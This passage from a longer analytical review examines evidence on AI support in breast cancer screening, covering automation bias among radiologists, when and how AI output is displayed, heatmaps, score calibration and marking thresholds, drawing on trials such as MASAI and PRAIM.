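In several other prospective studies, radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's output. The largest is ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that used AI as an independent reader. One radiologist and the AI together found 4% more cancers and recalled 4% fewer women than two radiologists did, according to Eisemann and colleagues. Hernström and colleagues describe a Hungarian study of 15,953 women that also used AI to select extra examinations for radiologists to discuss. The German study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* and the Aberdeen evaluation GEMINI likewise used AI to find women whom routine reading had not recalled.

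These studies show that AI can find cancers that radiologists have missed, but they can't show whether seeing the AI's output makes radiologists miss others. The output can influence decisions only at the consensus discussion, where participants may dismiss a cancer because the AI did not flag it. In ScreenTrustCAD, participants in these discussions recalled women flagged by both radiologists less often if the AI had not flagged them too.

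In a Spanish study of 11,998 women, both radiologists used AI. Hernström and colleagues report that, on ordinary mammograms, the detection rate was 8.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 in a matched group of women screened earlier. Recall rates were 6.6% and 6.2%, respectively. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the equipment, the staff and the women screened may have changed between the two periods.

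Pesapane describes a study, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast imaging specialists. This result may not conflict with the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, because sensitivity in that experiment fell only for cancers that the AI missed. Pesapane, however, says that the two studies point in opposite directions and that the human reader explains the difference.

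British evidence on how AI affects readers in routine screening is still limited. The Google system in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* ran on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, but its results were not used in the women's care. The study tested whether the software would work in the clinic and could not measure any effect on radiologists.

### Does a net gain mean that the laboratory effect is small?

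Reader experiments have found that radiologists miss many more cancers when the AI misses them, yet the large screening studies have found more cancers with AI. One interpretation is that the experiments exaggerate this effect, because radiologists responsible for real patients take more care and know when to overrule the software. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Allegretto that AI support lets radiologists "safely and efficiently increase the sensitivity in screening". *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, says the trial confirms a role for AI-supported reading in future mammography screening.

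The other interpretation is that a net gain can hide cancers that radiologists miss with AI but would have found alone. Those who take this view accept that the programme benefits, but argue that it could benefit more if radiologists still found those cancers. Pesapane adds that CAD was also widely adopted before large studies failed to find the expected benefit.

The AI group in MASAI found 76 more cancers than the control group, but its readers could still have missed some that double reading would have found. According to Lång and colleagues, earlier studies of the same software gave the highest risk score to 87% to 90% of cancers found at screening. If that held in the control group, 26 to 34 of its 262 cancers would have had a lower score. If seeing those scores led readers to miss 45% of such cancers, the proportion in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, they would miss 12 to 15.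 To finish 76 ahead despite those losses, the AI group would have had to find about 90 other cancers.

This estimate is only an illustration. Many of the cancers would have had a score of 8 or 9, which would hardly have reassured a radiologist, and the software might have marked them. But the estimate shows that the MASAI result is compatible with a large effect on the cancers that the AI misses. Detection rates, recall rates, workload and sensitivity can't settle the dispute, because none of them separates the cancers that radiologists found because of the AI from those they missed because of it.

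Interval cancers are more informative, since some of the cancers that readers dismiss because of an incorrect AI classification will cause symptoms before the next screen. But readers' mistakes are only one cause of interval cancers. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20% to 30% of interval cancers had highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. In MASAI's control group, that would be about 19 to 28 of the 93 women with interval cancers. The AI could have prevented 25 interval cancers and caused 14, and the trial would still have reported 82 in the AI group. Slow-growing cancers that readers dismissed would not appear in this count, because radiologists would find them at the next screen.

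The most direct evidence would come from examinations that the AI classifies as normal. If its output leads radiologists to overlook cancers, those who see it should find fewer cancers in these examinations than those who don't. In the Korean trial AI-STREAM, for example, radiologists found most of the cancers that the AI had missed, but only a comparison with radiologists reading without AI could show how many more they might have found unaided.

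PRAIM has such a comparison, because the software analysed the control group's examinations too. These are the examinations it tagged as normal:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations tagged as normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (12.3 per 1,000) | 1,162 (10.8 per 1,000) |
| Women who had a biopsy | 82 (0.53 per 1,000) | 86 (0.80 per 1,000) |
| Cancers found | 20 (0.13 per 1,000) | 25 (0.23 per 1,000) |

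At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group instead of 20. The 16-cancer gap could reflect cancers they overlooked because of the tag. But the difference is only borderline statistically significant, and the table does not adjust for which radiologists chose which viewer. Some radiologists in the control group may also have seen the tag in the worklist before opening their usual software.

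The recalls don't fit a simple account of automation bias. Radiologists who trusted the tag should have recalled fewer of these women, but the AI group had slightly more recalls. Fewer of the women recalled in that group then had a biopsy, perhaps because fewer of them had cancer or because the tag influenced the decision about a biopsy. The published figures are not enough to tell which.

In PRAIM, the "normal" tag can't have led radiologists to miss many of the cancers that double reading would have found. The 25 cancers tagged as normal were 2% of the 1,202 found in the control group. Even if radiologists with AI had missed every such cancer, the loss would have been far smaller than the 204 diagnoses that followed an alert. This is good evidence that the tag did little harm in PRAIM. The harm was small because the software rarely tagged a detectable cancer as normal, so the result doesn't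 show that radiologists resist the AI when it is wrong. A product that tags more cancers as normal could do much more harm with the same radiologists.

Two features of the study also limit how reassuring its results are. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, so the other read independently. Eisemann and colleagues also note that they collected the data while radiologists were still learning to use the software, and that its effect on them may change.

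MASAI could provide a better test because it assigned women to groups at random. The researchers did not run the AI on the control group's examinations during the trial, but Lång told Allegretto that they are now doing so to see whether AI reduces false positives in low-risk examinations and false negatives in high-risk ones. The same data could also show whether readers who saw a low score missed more cancers than readers who saw no score. Her team is also reviewing the interval cancers to determine which were visible on the earlier mammogram.

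That comparison would need to be between the AI group's single reader and the control group's first reader. Nearly all low-risk examinations in the AI group had one reader, while those in the control group had two, so the AI group might miss more cancers just because it lacked a second reader. The control group's first reader gave a verdict before the second reader saw the case, so neither an AI score nor a colleague's opinion had influenced it. The comparison still wouldn't be perfect, because radiologists who know that nobody else will read an examination may take more care over it.

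EDITH, a British trial that plans to include 660,000 women, may also eventually help, because the radiologists in one of its AI arms know the AI's result. It has not yet reported findings. Women in England are screened every three years, so the trial's count of interval cancers can't be complete before 2028.

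## Choosing when the reader sees the AI's answer

In both MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists saw part of the AI's output before they opened the mammogram and the rest only after looking at it. Other products show all the output at once, show it only when the reader asks, or never show it to the reader. Showing the output early gives it more influence over the reading, including when it is wrong, but showing it late or not at all gives readers less help with cancers they have overlooked.

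### Output visible from the start

Showing the AI's marks and scores as soon as the image opens adds no extra step, and a mark can draw attention to a cancer the reader would have overlooked. But this does nothing to stop wrong output from misleading readers, as Taib and colleagues found with the cancers their AI product had missed.

The main appeal of showing the AI's answer immediately is speed. Most comparisons with delayed display come from studies of older software for detecting nodules on lung CT. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several studies in which radiologists read faster but performed minimally worse when the marks appeared immediately than when they appeared after a first reading.

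The size of the time saving is unclear. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, the meta-analysis of lung nodule studies, compared each arrangement with unaided reading. Showing the AI's marks after a first reading added about 78 seconds per scan, and showing them from the start saved about 11 seconds, but neither difference was statistically significant. The confidence interval for showing them from the start ran from about eight minutes saved to about eight minutes added.

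### Reading first and looking at the AI second

Radiologists are often advised to record their own answer before they see the AI's. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the Food and Drug Administration required American radiologists to interpret a mammogram before seeing an older program's marks, and did not allow them to disregard a finding because the program had left it unmarked.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two times for showing AI output to 19 veterinary radiologists. All read the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight gave provisional answers before revealing the output, and could then change them. The AI scored each finding from 0 to 1 and flagged those scoring at least 0.6.

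| | AI from the start | AI after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that readers reported | 71% | 65% |
| – reported when the score was just below the threshold (0.55–0.59) | 20% | 25% |
| – reported when the score was just above it (0.60–0.65) | 48% | 40% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
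| Median time per image | 152 s | 139 s |

*For findings on which radiologists usually agree.

Readers who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it more often, apparently both when it was right and when it was wrong, although the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The effect is clearest near the threshold above which the AI flags a finding, where findings with and without a flag should look much alike. Readers who saw the output from the start reported 28 percentage points more of the findings just above the threshold than of those just below it. The gap was 15 points among readers who saw the output later. They had given nearly all their answers before seeing any flags, so most of their gap must have another cause, and showing the output early added roughly 13 points.

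Having radiologists read first can replace automation bias with under-reliance. Showing the AI's answer later reduced its influence mainly because readers then ignored it. The eight readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers and kept their answer in about 95% of their disagreements with the AI. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements, judged by the majority opinion of 10 to 13 expert radiologists. Nishikawa's mammography readers, who had also committed to an answer first, ignored 71% of the correct marks.

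Having radiologists read the mammogram before they see the AI's answer doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. In a Milan study, wrong suggestions misled radiologists in 65 of 180 readings when the AI's answer came first and in 61 of 180 when it came second, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Even this small difference may exaggerate the benefit of reading first, because the 65 can include answers that would have been wrong anyway, while the 61 are all correct answers that radiologists changed. The Milan researchers still suggest that radiologists read unaided first.

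The two experiments may have produced different results because changing an answer was easier in Milan, where the wrong suggestions were only one category away from the AI's original output. The veterinary radiologists had just worked through 33 questions about an image and would have had to reopen them to change their answers. They also spent no measurable extra time on the task, but their speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a substantial delay.

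### An alert that appears only after a negative reading

The alert in PRAIM is a more restricted form of delayed display. It can prompt a recall but gives no reason to drop one. A radiologist who has noticed a cancer that the AI missed will not see an image without AI marks that casts doubt on the finding. The American rule for older programs had the same purpose, but radiologists could see the program's full output, so the rule relied on them to follow it. Lehman and colleagues suspected that radiologists overlooked unmarked cancers despite the rule.

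Radiologists can still accept a false alert or reject a correct one, and they may do the first reading less carefully. The alert also can't reduce false recalls, because it never appears when the radiologist already wants to recall the woman.

The alerts add little reading time. Eisemann and colleagues report a median reading time of 99 seconds for examinations that qualified for an alert and 30 seconds for those with no label. Because alerts appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, the extra 69 seconds average out to about 0.6 seconds per examination across the whole AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, which could have increased the number of consensus conferences by at most 3%, and 541 of the women with accepted alerts were recalled.

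### Output only where the reader asks for it

Radiologists often notice a cancer but misjudge it, and a computer's score for that spot might help them decide. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation built for this purpose. It showed no computer marks or scores until the reader clicked on a suspicious area. If ImageChecker, the older detection program, had marked that area, the workstation displayed the area's outline and a malignancy score. Readers could not display all the marks at once.

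Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with mammogram-reading skills read 120 Dutch screening cases with and without this help. Forty of the women had a cancer that was visible in retrospect but that the original screening had missed. The researchers measured the share of cancers that readers located correctly, averaged over recall thresholds at which they would recall up to 10% of the healthy women:

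| | Without the computer | With scores on request | Scores combined afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Five non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine readers | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall gain from scores on request was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but most of it came from the non-radiologists. One of the four radiologists did worse with the system. The radiologists had practised on fewer cases than the non-radiologists (10 to 30, compared with 60), which may have limited their gain.

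For the last column, the researchers averaged the reader's score for each unaided finding with the computer's score. The radiologists did better this way than when they weighed the computer's score themselves. With only four radiologists, this could be chance, but it suggests they gave the computer's score too little weight.

Showing output only on request spares readers many false marks. On average, they never clicked on 274 of the 546 false marks available. But readers can't ask about a cancer they haven't noticed. On average, they neither clicked on nor reported 5 of the 41 regions that the program had marked correctly. For the radiologists among them, the average was 6.5.

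The program had failed to mark 7 of the 40 cancers. A reader who clicked on one of these would have seen no mark, and might have taken that as reassurance and dropped a correct suspicion. On-request display therefore does not prevent the error that did the most harm in Taib and colleagues' experiment. On-request display added about one second to an average reading time of 85 seconds, and about three seconds for the radiologists.

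### Keeping the AI as a separate reader

Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025), in *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, compared using the AI as an independent reader, whose output the radiologist does not see, with showing the output to the radiologist. Their 26 radiologists read 150 examinations, 30 of them with cancer, first unaided and then, at least 15 days later, with the AI's marks and scores. The researchers simulated double reading by combining unaided readings with each other or with the AI's result. They counted a breast as positive if either reader did:

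| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist without AI | 69.2% | 90.8% |
| AI alone | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| One radiologist who sees the AI's output | 84.5% | 91.8% |
| Two radiologists without AI | 87.4% | 84.0% |
| One radiologist and the AI, separately | 91.8% | 83.0% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's output were barely more sensitive than the AI alone. Yet the figures imply that they found about half of the five cancers the AI missed when they read unaided. Keeping their unaided reading separate from the AI's preserved these finds and detected about two more of the 30 cancers than aided reading did. When reading with the AI, the radiologists must have rejected some of its correct marks, dropped some correct suspicions of their own, or both. The aided session always came second, so practice may have improved its results. If so, the true advantage of separate reading is larger.

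This advantage came with about 46 false positives among the 270 healthy breasts, compared with 22 for aided reading. The simulation had no arbitration, which would have removed many of these false positives but also some of the cancers. In Warren and colleagues' study, one reader and the AI flagged 65.4% of all the cancers diagnosed by the end of follow-up, but only 49.2% remained flagged after arbitration. For two human readers, the share fell from 55.7% to 48.0%. The 91.8% in the simulation is therefore an upper limit on what a programme with arbitration would achieve.

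The arbitrators saw the AI's boxes on the image and the human reader's opinion on paper, so hiding the AI from the first reader postponed its influence until arbitration.

Replacing the second reader with AI halves the number of initial readings but creates more disagreements. In Warren and colleagues' study, arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every recall. The researchers estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Under the same assumption, their published counts give a smaller saving of about a third at each centre. That is close to the 32% in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which simulated the same change. The AI also could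 not process 8.7% of the examinations, which would still need two human readers.

A programme can limit the extra arbitration by using the AI as second reader only when it agrees with the first reader that no recall is needed. De Vries and colleagues simulated this in Aberdeen and combined it with their live review of women whom only the AI had flagged. The combination would find 10.4% more cancers than routine double reading, with almost the same recall rate. It would reduce human readings by 31% if one person settled each arbitrated case, but by only 19% if three people did.

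Frazer and colleagues (2024) simulated five ways of adding AI to screening in Victoria, Australia. Using AI as a second reader or as a filter for high-confidence cases improved sensitivity by 1.9% to 2.5% and specificity by up to 0.6%. Simulated results are less certain than trial results because radiologists may read differently once they know that the only other reader is a computer.

### Sorting as a hidden cue

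Even when the AI only decides how many people read an examination or in what order, a radiologist who knows which group the AI put an examination in knows its answer before opening the image.

In PRAIM's control group, radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 167 women overall, but in only 1 in 4,300 of those whose examinations the software had tagged as normal and 1 in 80 of the rest. A radiologist who sees the normal tag therefore has good reason to expect a normal image, and may search it less carefully or explain away a faint abnormality.

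Eisemann and colleagues found that radiologists in the AI group took a median of 16 seconds to read examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds to read those with no tag. The software offers a separate list of tagged examinations for faster reading. Tagged examinations are probably easier to read, which would explain part of the difference. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so the effect of the tag itself is unknown.

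Sorting can also affect how radiologists read the examinations that remain. Wolfe, whom Hall quotes, notes that setting aside half of the examinations would raise the share of women with cancer among the rest only from 0.4% to 0.8%. He asks whether readers would behave as if the share were much higher. If they did, they might recall too many healthy women.

Even when the score is hidden, readers may recognise low-risk examinations from their position in the worklist or from the lack of a planned second reading. To avoid this, a service could mix the risk groups in random order and assign the second reader only after the first has finished. MASAI's researchers instead chose to show the score early.

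Radiologists could also skip the low-risk group entirely. The AI then couldn't mislead a reader about those women, but no reader could correct its mistakes. Eisemann and colleagues estimated the effect of leaving the examinations tagged as normal unread in PRAIM. The AI group's advantage in cancer detection would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%, and its recall rate would have been 15% below the control group's. Radiologists would have read 57% fewer examinations but missed the 20 cancers they found in the tagged group.

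AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a strategy in which the AI makes the recall decision whenever its prediction is confident, and two radiologists read the rest. Radiologists don't read the confident positives or the confident negatives, so a confident false alarm would also go unchecked at the reading stage.

### The options compared

Programmes can combine these arrangements, as PRAIM did with its tag and delayed alert, but the safeguard in one does not remove the weakness of another. For example, the alert does not help radiologists find a cancer in an examination that the software has tagged as normal.

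| When readers see the output | Errors it can reduce | Errors it leaves open | Time and arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | Overlooking a cancer that the AI marks | Accepting false marks, dropping unmarked cancers, searching less | Usually faster than delayed display on lung CT |
| After a recorded first reading | Following wrong output, searching less from the start | Changing correct answers, ignoring correct marks | No measurable delay in the veterinary study, possibly slower on lung CT |
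| As an alert after a negative reading | Overlooking a marked cancer, without casting doubt on positive readings | Accepting false alerts, rejecting correct ones, a careless first reading | About 0.6 seconds per examination and at most 3% more conferences in PRAIM |
| On request for a chosen area | Misjudging a visible cancer, distraction by false marks | Overlooking a cancer, dropping one when a click shows nothing | About 1 second per case |
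| At arbitration, with the AI as an independent reader | AI influence on the first reader | Arbitrators rejecting correct flags, cancers that both readers miss | About a third less reading time, 22% to 142% more arbitrations |
| Before opening the image, through sorting | Missing cancers in the high-risk group, needless recalls in the low-risk group | Careless reading of the low-risk group | 44% fewer readings in MASAI |
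| Never, with the low-risk group left unread | AI influence on readers in that group | Every cancer that the AI places in that group | 57% fewer examinations to read in the PRAIM calculation |

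## Choosing what the AI shows the reader

An AI product can show only a BI-RADS category, or it can add a heatmap, a score or a warning that the classification is uncertain. It can mark many regions or few. Developers hope these additions will help radiologists tell correct classifications from incorrect ones, and researchers have tested several of them by deliberately showing radiologists some incorrect classifications.

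### A heatmap beside the wrong answer

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, a Milan study by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, reports the result most favourable to heatmaps. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, with at least a month between sessions. They read first without AI, then with a category suggested by an AI system, and finally with both the category and a heatmap made using a method called Grad-CAM.

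The researchers moved 30% of the AI's categories by one step and did not tell the radiologists. In half of the readings with altered categories, the radiologist saw the AI's suggestion first. In the other half, the radiologist gave an answer before seeing it. AuntMinnieEurope reports how often the wrong suggestions prevailed:

| | AI without heatmap | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown first, and the radiologist followed it | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
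| Suggestion shown second, and the radiologist revised towards it | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong suggestions shown first, and the two most experienced followed 30.0%. With heatmaps, the figure for the least experienced fell to 20.0%, while the most experienced still went wrong in about one case in six. Each of these figures comes from only two radiologists.

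Errors fell by half only on the mammograms where the researchers had planted a wrong AI category, though OC Academy's *How Explainable AI Protects Radiologists from Costly Bias* (2026) describes the result as "reducing diagnostic errors by half". On the mammograms whose categories the researchers had not changed, accuracy rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps, and some of that gain presumably came from the AI's category rather than the heatmaps.

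The heatmap session came last for every reader. By then the radiologists had seen each image twice and worked through a session with an AI that was often wrong. They may have become more wary of it, or better at reading those 200 mammograms. A second group that used the AI twice without heatmaps would have shown how much of the improvement came from repetition.

The published odds ratios also don't match the counts. Without heatmaps, the odds of following a wrong suggestion shown first were 65 to 115, and with heatmaps they were 32 to 148. This gives an odds ratio of 0.38, but the researchers' adjusted model gives 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). For suggestions shown second, the counts give 0.41 and the model 0.61. Adjusting for differences between readers and between cases usually moves an odds ratio away from 1, so the adjustment alone would not explain why the model's ratios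 are closer to 1. The published figures aren't ratios of the percentages either, since those would be 0.49 and 0.51.

The confidence interval is only about half as wide as one would expect from two sets of 180 readings, so the model may have included many readings besides those with altered categories. AuntMinnieEurope gives no explanation. The choice matters because an odds ratio of 0.56 would lower the rate at which radiologists followed the AI from 36% to about 24%, a reduction of a third rather than half.

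### Experiments in which explanations helped less

The Amsterdam study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, tested explanations on 92 radiologists, who assigned a category to each breast in 15 mammograms, for a total of 2,760 decisions. The researchers invented the AI's 30 suggestions and made 8 of them wrong: six were off by one category and two were off by two. They told participants that the AI was real.

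Participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. One group had no other aid. A second group could also open a heatmap, and a third could open a heatmap and a bar chart of "case attributes". The chart showed how much features such as the shape and margin of a lesion, or the woman's age, had supposedly contributed to the suggestion. Four other groups had all these aids, and three of them first watched a video about AI's strengths, its weaknesses or both.

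Radiologists chose the correct category in 78% of decisions when the AI's suggestion was right and in 28% when it was wrong. Errors did not differ significantly between groups given different explanations or shown different videos. The largest average errors occurred on the two breasts where the AI was off by two categories, so even large mistakes influenced readers. As in the Cologne study, nobody read the same mammograms without AI, so the 50-point gap may partly exist because the images with wrong suggestions were harder.

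The study barely tested the bar charts, because participants opened them for more than two seconds in only 9% of the cases where they could. They opened the heatmap in 83% of cases, so lack of interest can't explain why it didn't help.

The study included 2,760 decisions, but its evidence on wrong suggestions shown without a heatmap is probably limited. Only one of the seven groups had no heatmap. If the groups were of equal size, it contained about 13 radiologists, who would have made roughly 100 decisions about breasts with wrong suggestions.

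The measure of error may also have hidden a benefit from the heatmaps. The researchers reported average errors of 0.06 and 0.05 categories for radiologists with more and less experience of AI. Since 36% of all answers were wrong by at least one category, the averages can be that small only if answers that were too high cancelled out answers that were too low. Four of the planted errors were too high and four were too low. If the researchers also used average error to compare the explanation groups, a heatmap could have prevented half of the misled answers and left the average almost unchanged.

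A larger experiment used chest X-rays. RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes how 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight cases with advice from a simulated AI that was right three quarters of the time. They looked at each X-ray before opening the advice. Some of the advice came with a local explanation, a box around the suspicious area. The rest came with a global explanation, which consisted of similar images from earlier patients. The physicians' diagnostic accuracy was:

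| AI advice | Local explanation (box) | Global explanation (similar images) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes improved accuracy when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the 2.5-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The physicians also accepted or rejected advice faster when it came with a box, even when the advice was wrong. The researchers take this as a sign that boxes may encourage physicians to trust advice without checking it.

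Boxes still lead to higher accuracy on average. If the advice is right three quarters of the time, the figures imply an overall accuracy of about 75% with boxes and 70% with similar images. Even if the 2.5-point loss is real, boxes would do better as long as the advice was right more than a quarter of the time.

Every physician in that experiment received some kind of explanation, so the results can't show whether an explanation is better than none. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared advice with and without marks on the image, and physicians who were not specialists in the task benefited from the marks. But all the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether marks would also have made wrong advice more persuasive.

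Heatmaps can mislead when readers have to work out for themselves what they mean. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022) reports a Munich study in which four radiologists judged whether 200 suspicious masses were benign or malignant. They answered unaided, then saw a heatmap, then the AI's answer and its stated certainty, and could revise their answer after each step. Their accuracy was 75.0% unaided, 75.3% with the heatmap alone and 77.8% with everything. When they changed an answer because of the heatmap alone, the change was wrong 55% of the time, against a comparison figure of 37% in the paper. The network had mostly highlighted the border between the mass and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists were looking for features such as asymmetry and distortion.

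### Why the results may differ

The three experiments with planted errors asked somewhat different questions:

| | Milan | Amsterdam | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 6 | 92 | 220 |
| Wrong suggestions | 30%, off by one category | 27%, off by one or two categories | 25%, wrong diagnosis |
| Comparison | Heatmap or none, same readers, heatmap last | Heatmap or none, different readers | Box or similar images |
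| Source of the explanation | An AI model | A radiologist's drawing | A simulated AI |
| Effect when the AI was wrong | Readers followed about half as often | No significant difference in errors | No clear difference in accuracy |

The errors in the Milan study may have been easier to notice than real AI errors, because the researchers changed the category but presumably kept the heatmap from the model's original analysis. If the model had rated a mass as category 4 and the researchers lowered this to 3, the heatmap would still have highlighted the mass as it did for a 4, and a radiologist might have noticed the mismatch. When a real AI system makes a mistake, the same faulty analysis produces both the category and the heatmap, so the two are more likely to agree.

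OC Academy suggests that heatmaps help because a radiologist can see when the algorithm has used healthy tissue to reach its classification. That could work for some real errors, but it probably doesn't explain the Milan result, because the researchers created the wrong categories without changing which areas the model used. A simpler possibility is that the heatmap made radiologists look at the lesion again before they answered. Testing heatmaps on a model's own mistakes would help show whether they protect readers in practice.

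In the Amsterdam study, a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand around the areas most likely to seem abnormal. In 52% of cases, participants opened the heatmap before the AI's suggestion, so they were often using it to decide where to look rather than to check a suggestion they hadn't yet seen. The researchers think heatmaps may serve as a shortcut, drawing attention to one area and away from the rest.

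Explanations also differ in which mistakes they can reveal. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists about AI that determines how far a cancer has spread. They said one kind of explanation let them verify individual lesions but not how the AI got from the lesions to the stage. Another kind followed clinical reasoning more closely and earned the most trust, but took more mental effort to use. Similarly, a heatmap on a mammogram can show that the AI has marked a skin fold by mistake, but it is less useful for deciding whether a real mass belongs in category 3 or 4.

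The Milan result therefore justifies testing heatmaps further, but it is too little to rely on. Pesapane, who led that study, warns in his commentary that a heatmap shows "where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He recommends treating a heatmap as a reason to look again. If the software provides explanations only for the regions it marks, none of this helps with a cancer it has left unmarked.

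### When a score looks like a probability

Many products print a number from 0 to 100, which radiologists can easily mistake for the chance of cancer. Pesapane notes, for example, that a score of 87 does not mean the woman has an 87% chance of cancer. It would mean that only if the software were calibrated, so that 87 of every 100 women with that score had cancer. An AI can nearly always score cancers higher than healthy breasts without its scores matching probabilities at all.

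A score can also be calibrated in one population and badly wrong in another. The correction uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds of cancer in the clinic = odds implied by the score × (odds of cancer in the clinic's population / odds of cancer in the calibration set)

Suppose a developer calibrated the software on a set in which half of the women had cancer. In that set, a score of 87 means an 87% chance of cancer, or odds of 0.87/0.13, which is about 6.7. In screening, 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, so the odds before seeing the score are 0.006/0.994, or about 0.006, compared with 1 in the calibration set. If cancers and healthy breasts look the same in both populations, a woman who scores 87 in screening has odds of 6.7 × 0.006 = 0.04, or about a 4% chance of cancer. That is well above the average of 0.6% and justifies a careful look, but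 a radiologist who believes the chance is 87% will find it hard to dismiss the mark.

Readers can make the opposite mistake with low scores. On the same invented scale, a score of 35 corresponds to a chance of about 0.3%, half that of the average woman, so it is reassuring. A 35% chance of cancer would put the woman in BI-RADS category 4B, which calls for a biopsy. Taib and colleagues' readers dropped most of their recalls of a healthy woman whose highest mark scored 35, which suggests that they took the number as a low grade rather than a literal probability. They could not have known from the number alone which interpretation was right.

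Developers sometimes adjust an AI's scoring scale to make it easier to use. In a hospital experiment, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2026) rescaled an AI's scores for three diseases so that 50 always separated negative from positive results. They labelled the ends of the scale "unlikely" and "likely". This gives the reader a consistent cut-off, but a score of 50 no longer means an even chance of disease.

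The percentages shown to Jungmann's readers came directly from the network's classification scores. All four radiologists said the displayed certainty affected their trust, and that a value of 70% to 80% together with a plausible heatmap would lead them to revise their answer. The network was right for about 73% of the masses, slightly less often than the unaided radiologists. A displayed certainty can help readers decide when to follow the AI only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and Jungmann and colleagues did not report how often the AI was right at each level.

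In RSNA's press release on the Cologne experiment, Dratsch recommends that products show the probability of each output to reduce automation bias. But a wrong probability can do as much harm as a wrong category. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, where the AI's advice consisted only of misleading percentages, less experienced residents chose the correct next step less than half the time.

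A developer could instead express the score as a frequency in the population where the software is used, such as "about 1 in 25 women with this result has cancer". The developer would have to check that figure against local outcomes and update it when the software or the population changed. No experiment described here has tested whether such wording changes how readers respond to incorrect classifications.

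### How many regions to mark

Taib and colleagues recommend setting thresholds to minimise missed cancers, but they tested only one threshold. Their experiment therefore did not show what readers would have done if the same cancers had carried a low-scoring mark.

In a group of 10,000 women with 60 cancers, moving from the higher to the lower of the two thresholds evaluated by Milch and colleagues would flag about 12 more cancers and 2,780 more examinations, or roughly 236 additional flags for each additional cancer flagged. For most of those cancers, the flag wouldn't change whether a reader finds them. If leaving a cancer unflagged lowers the chance that a reader finds it by 32 percentage points, flagging 12 more would prevent readers from missing about four. That is about 740 additional flags for each miss prevented, not counting any cancers that readers would have overlooked even without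 AI.

The saving would be smaller if readers treated low-scoring marks as reassurance, and larger if marks led them to find cancers they would have missed unaided. A reader experiment could measure both effects by showing each cancer that scored between the two thresholds to half of the readers with a mark and to the other half without one.

A lower threshold may also lead readers to trust unflagged examinations more. At Milch's higher threshold, about 1 in 560 unflagged women would have cancer, and at the lower one about 1 in 1,600.

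A product can use different thresholds for different purposes. The software that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested in Stockholm marked regions with a score of at least 10 but counted an examination as positive only from 40. Marks between those values show the reader where to look without flagging the examination for recall. However, a radiologist who knows about the higher threshold may take a score of 25 as a negative result for the whole examination. Showing only the location would avoid that, but the reader could not tell low-scoring marks from high-scoring ones.

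A display whose marks become stronger as the score rises might reduce the jump in reported findings that Fogliato and colleagues found at the threshold among veterinary radiologists. It would still need a minimum score for showing a mark.

### Telling readers when the AI is unsure

An uncertainty display indicates how reliable a particular AI classification is. This is separate from the risk of cancer, since uncertainty can be high or low whether the AI classifies a breast as healthy or cancerous. If incorrect classifications usually have high uncertainty, readers can ignore the AI when uncertainty is high and follow it otherwise.

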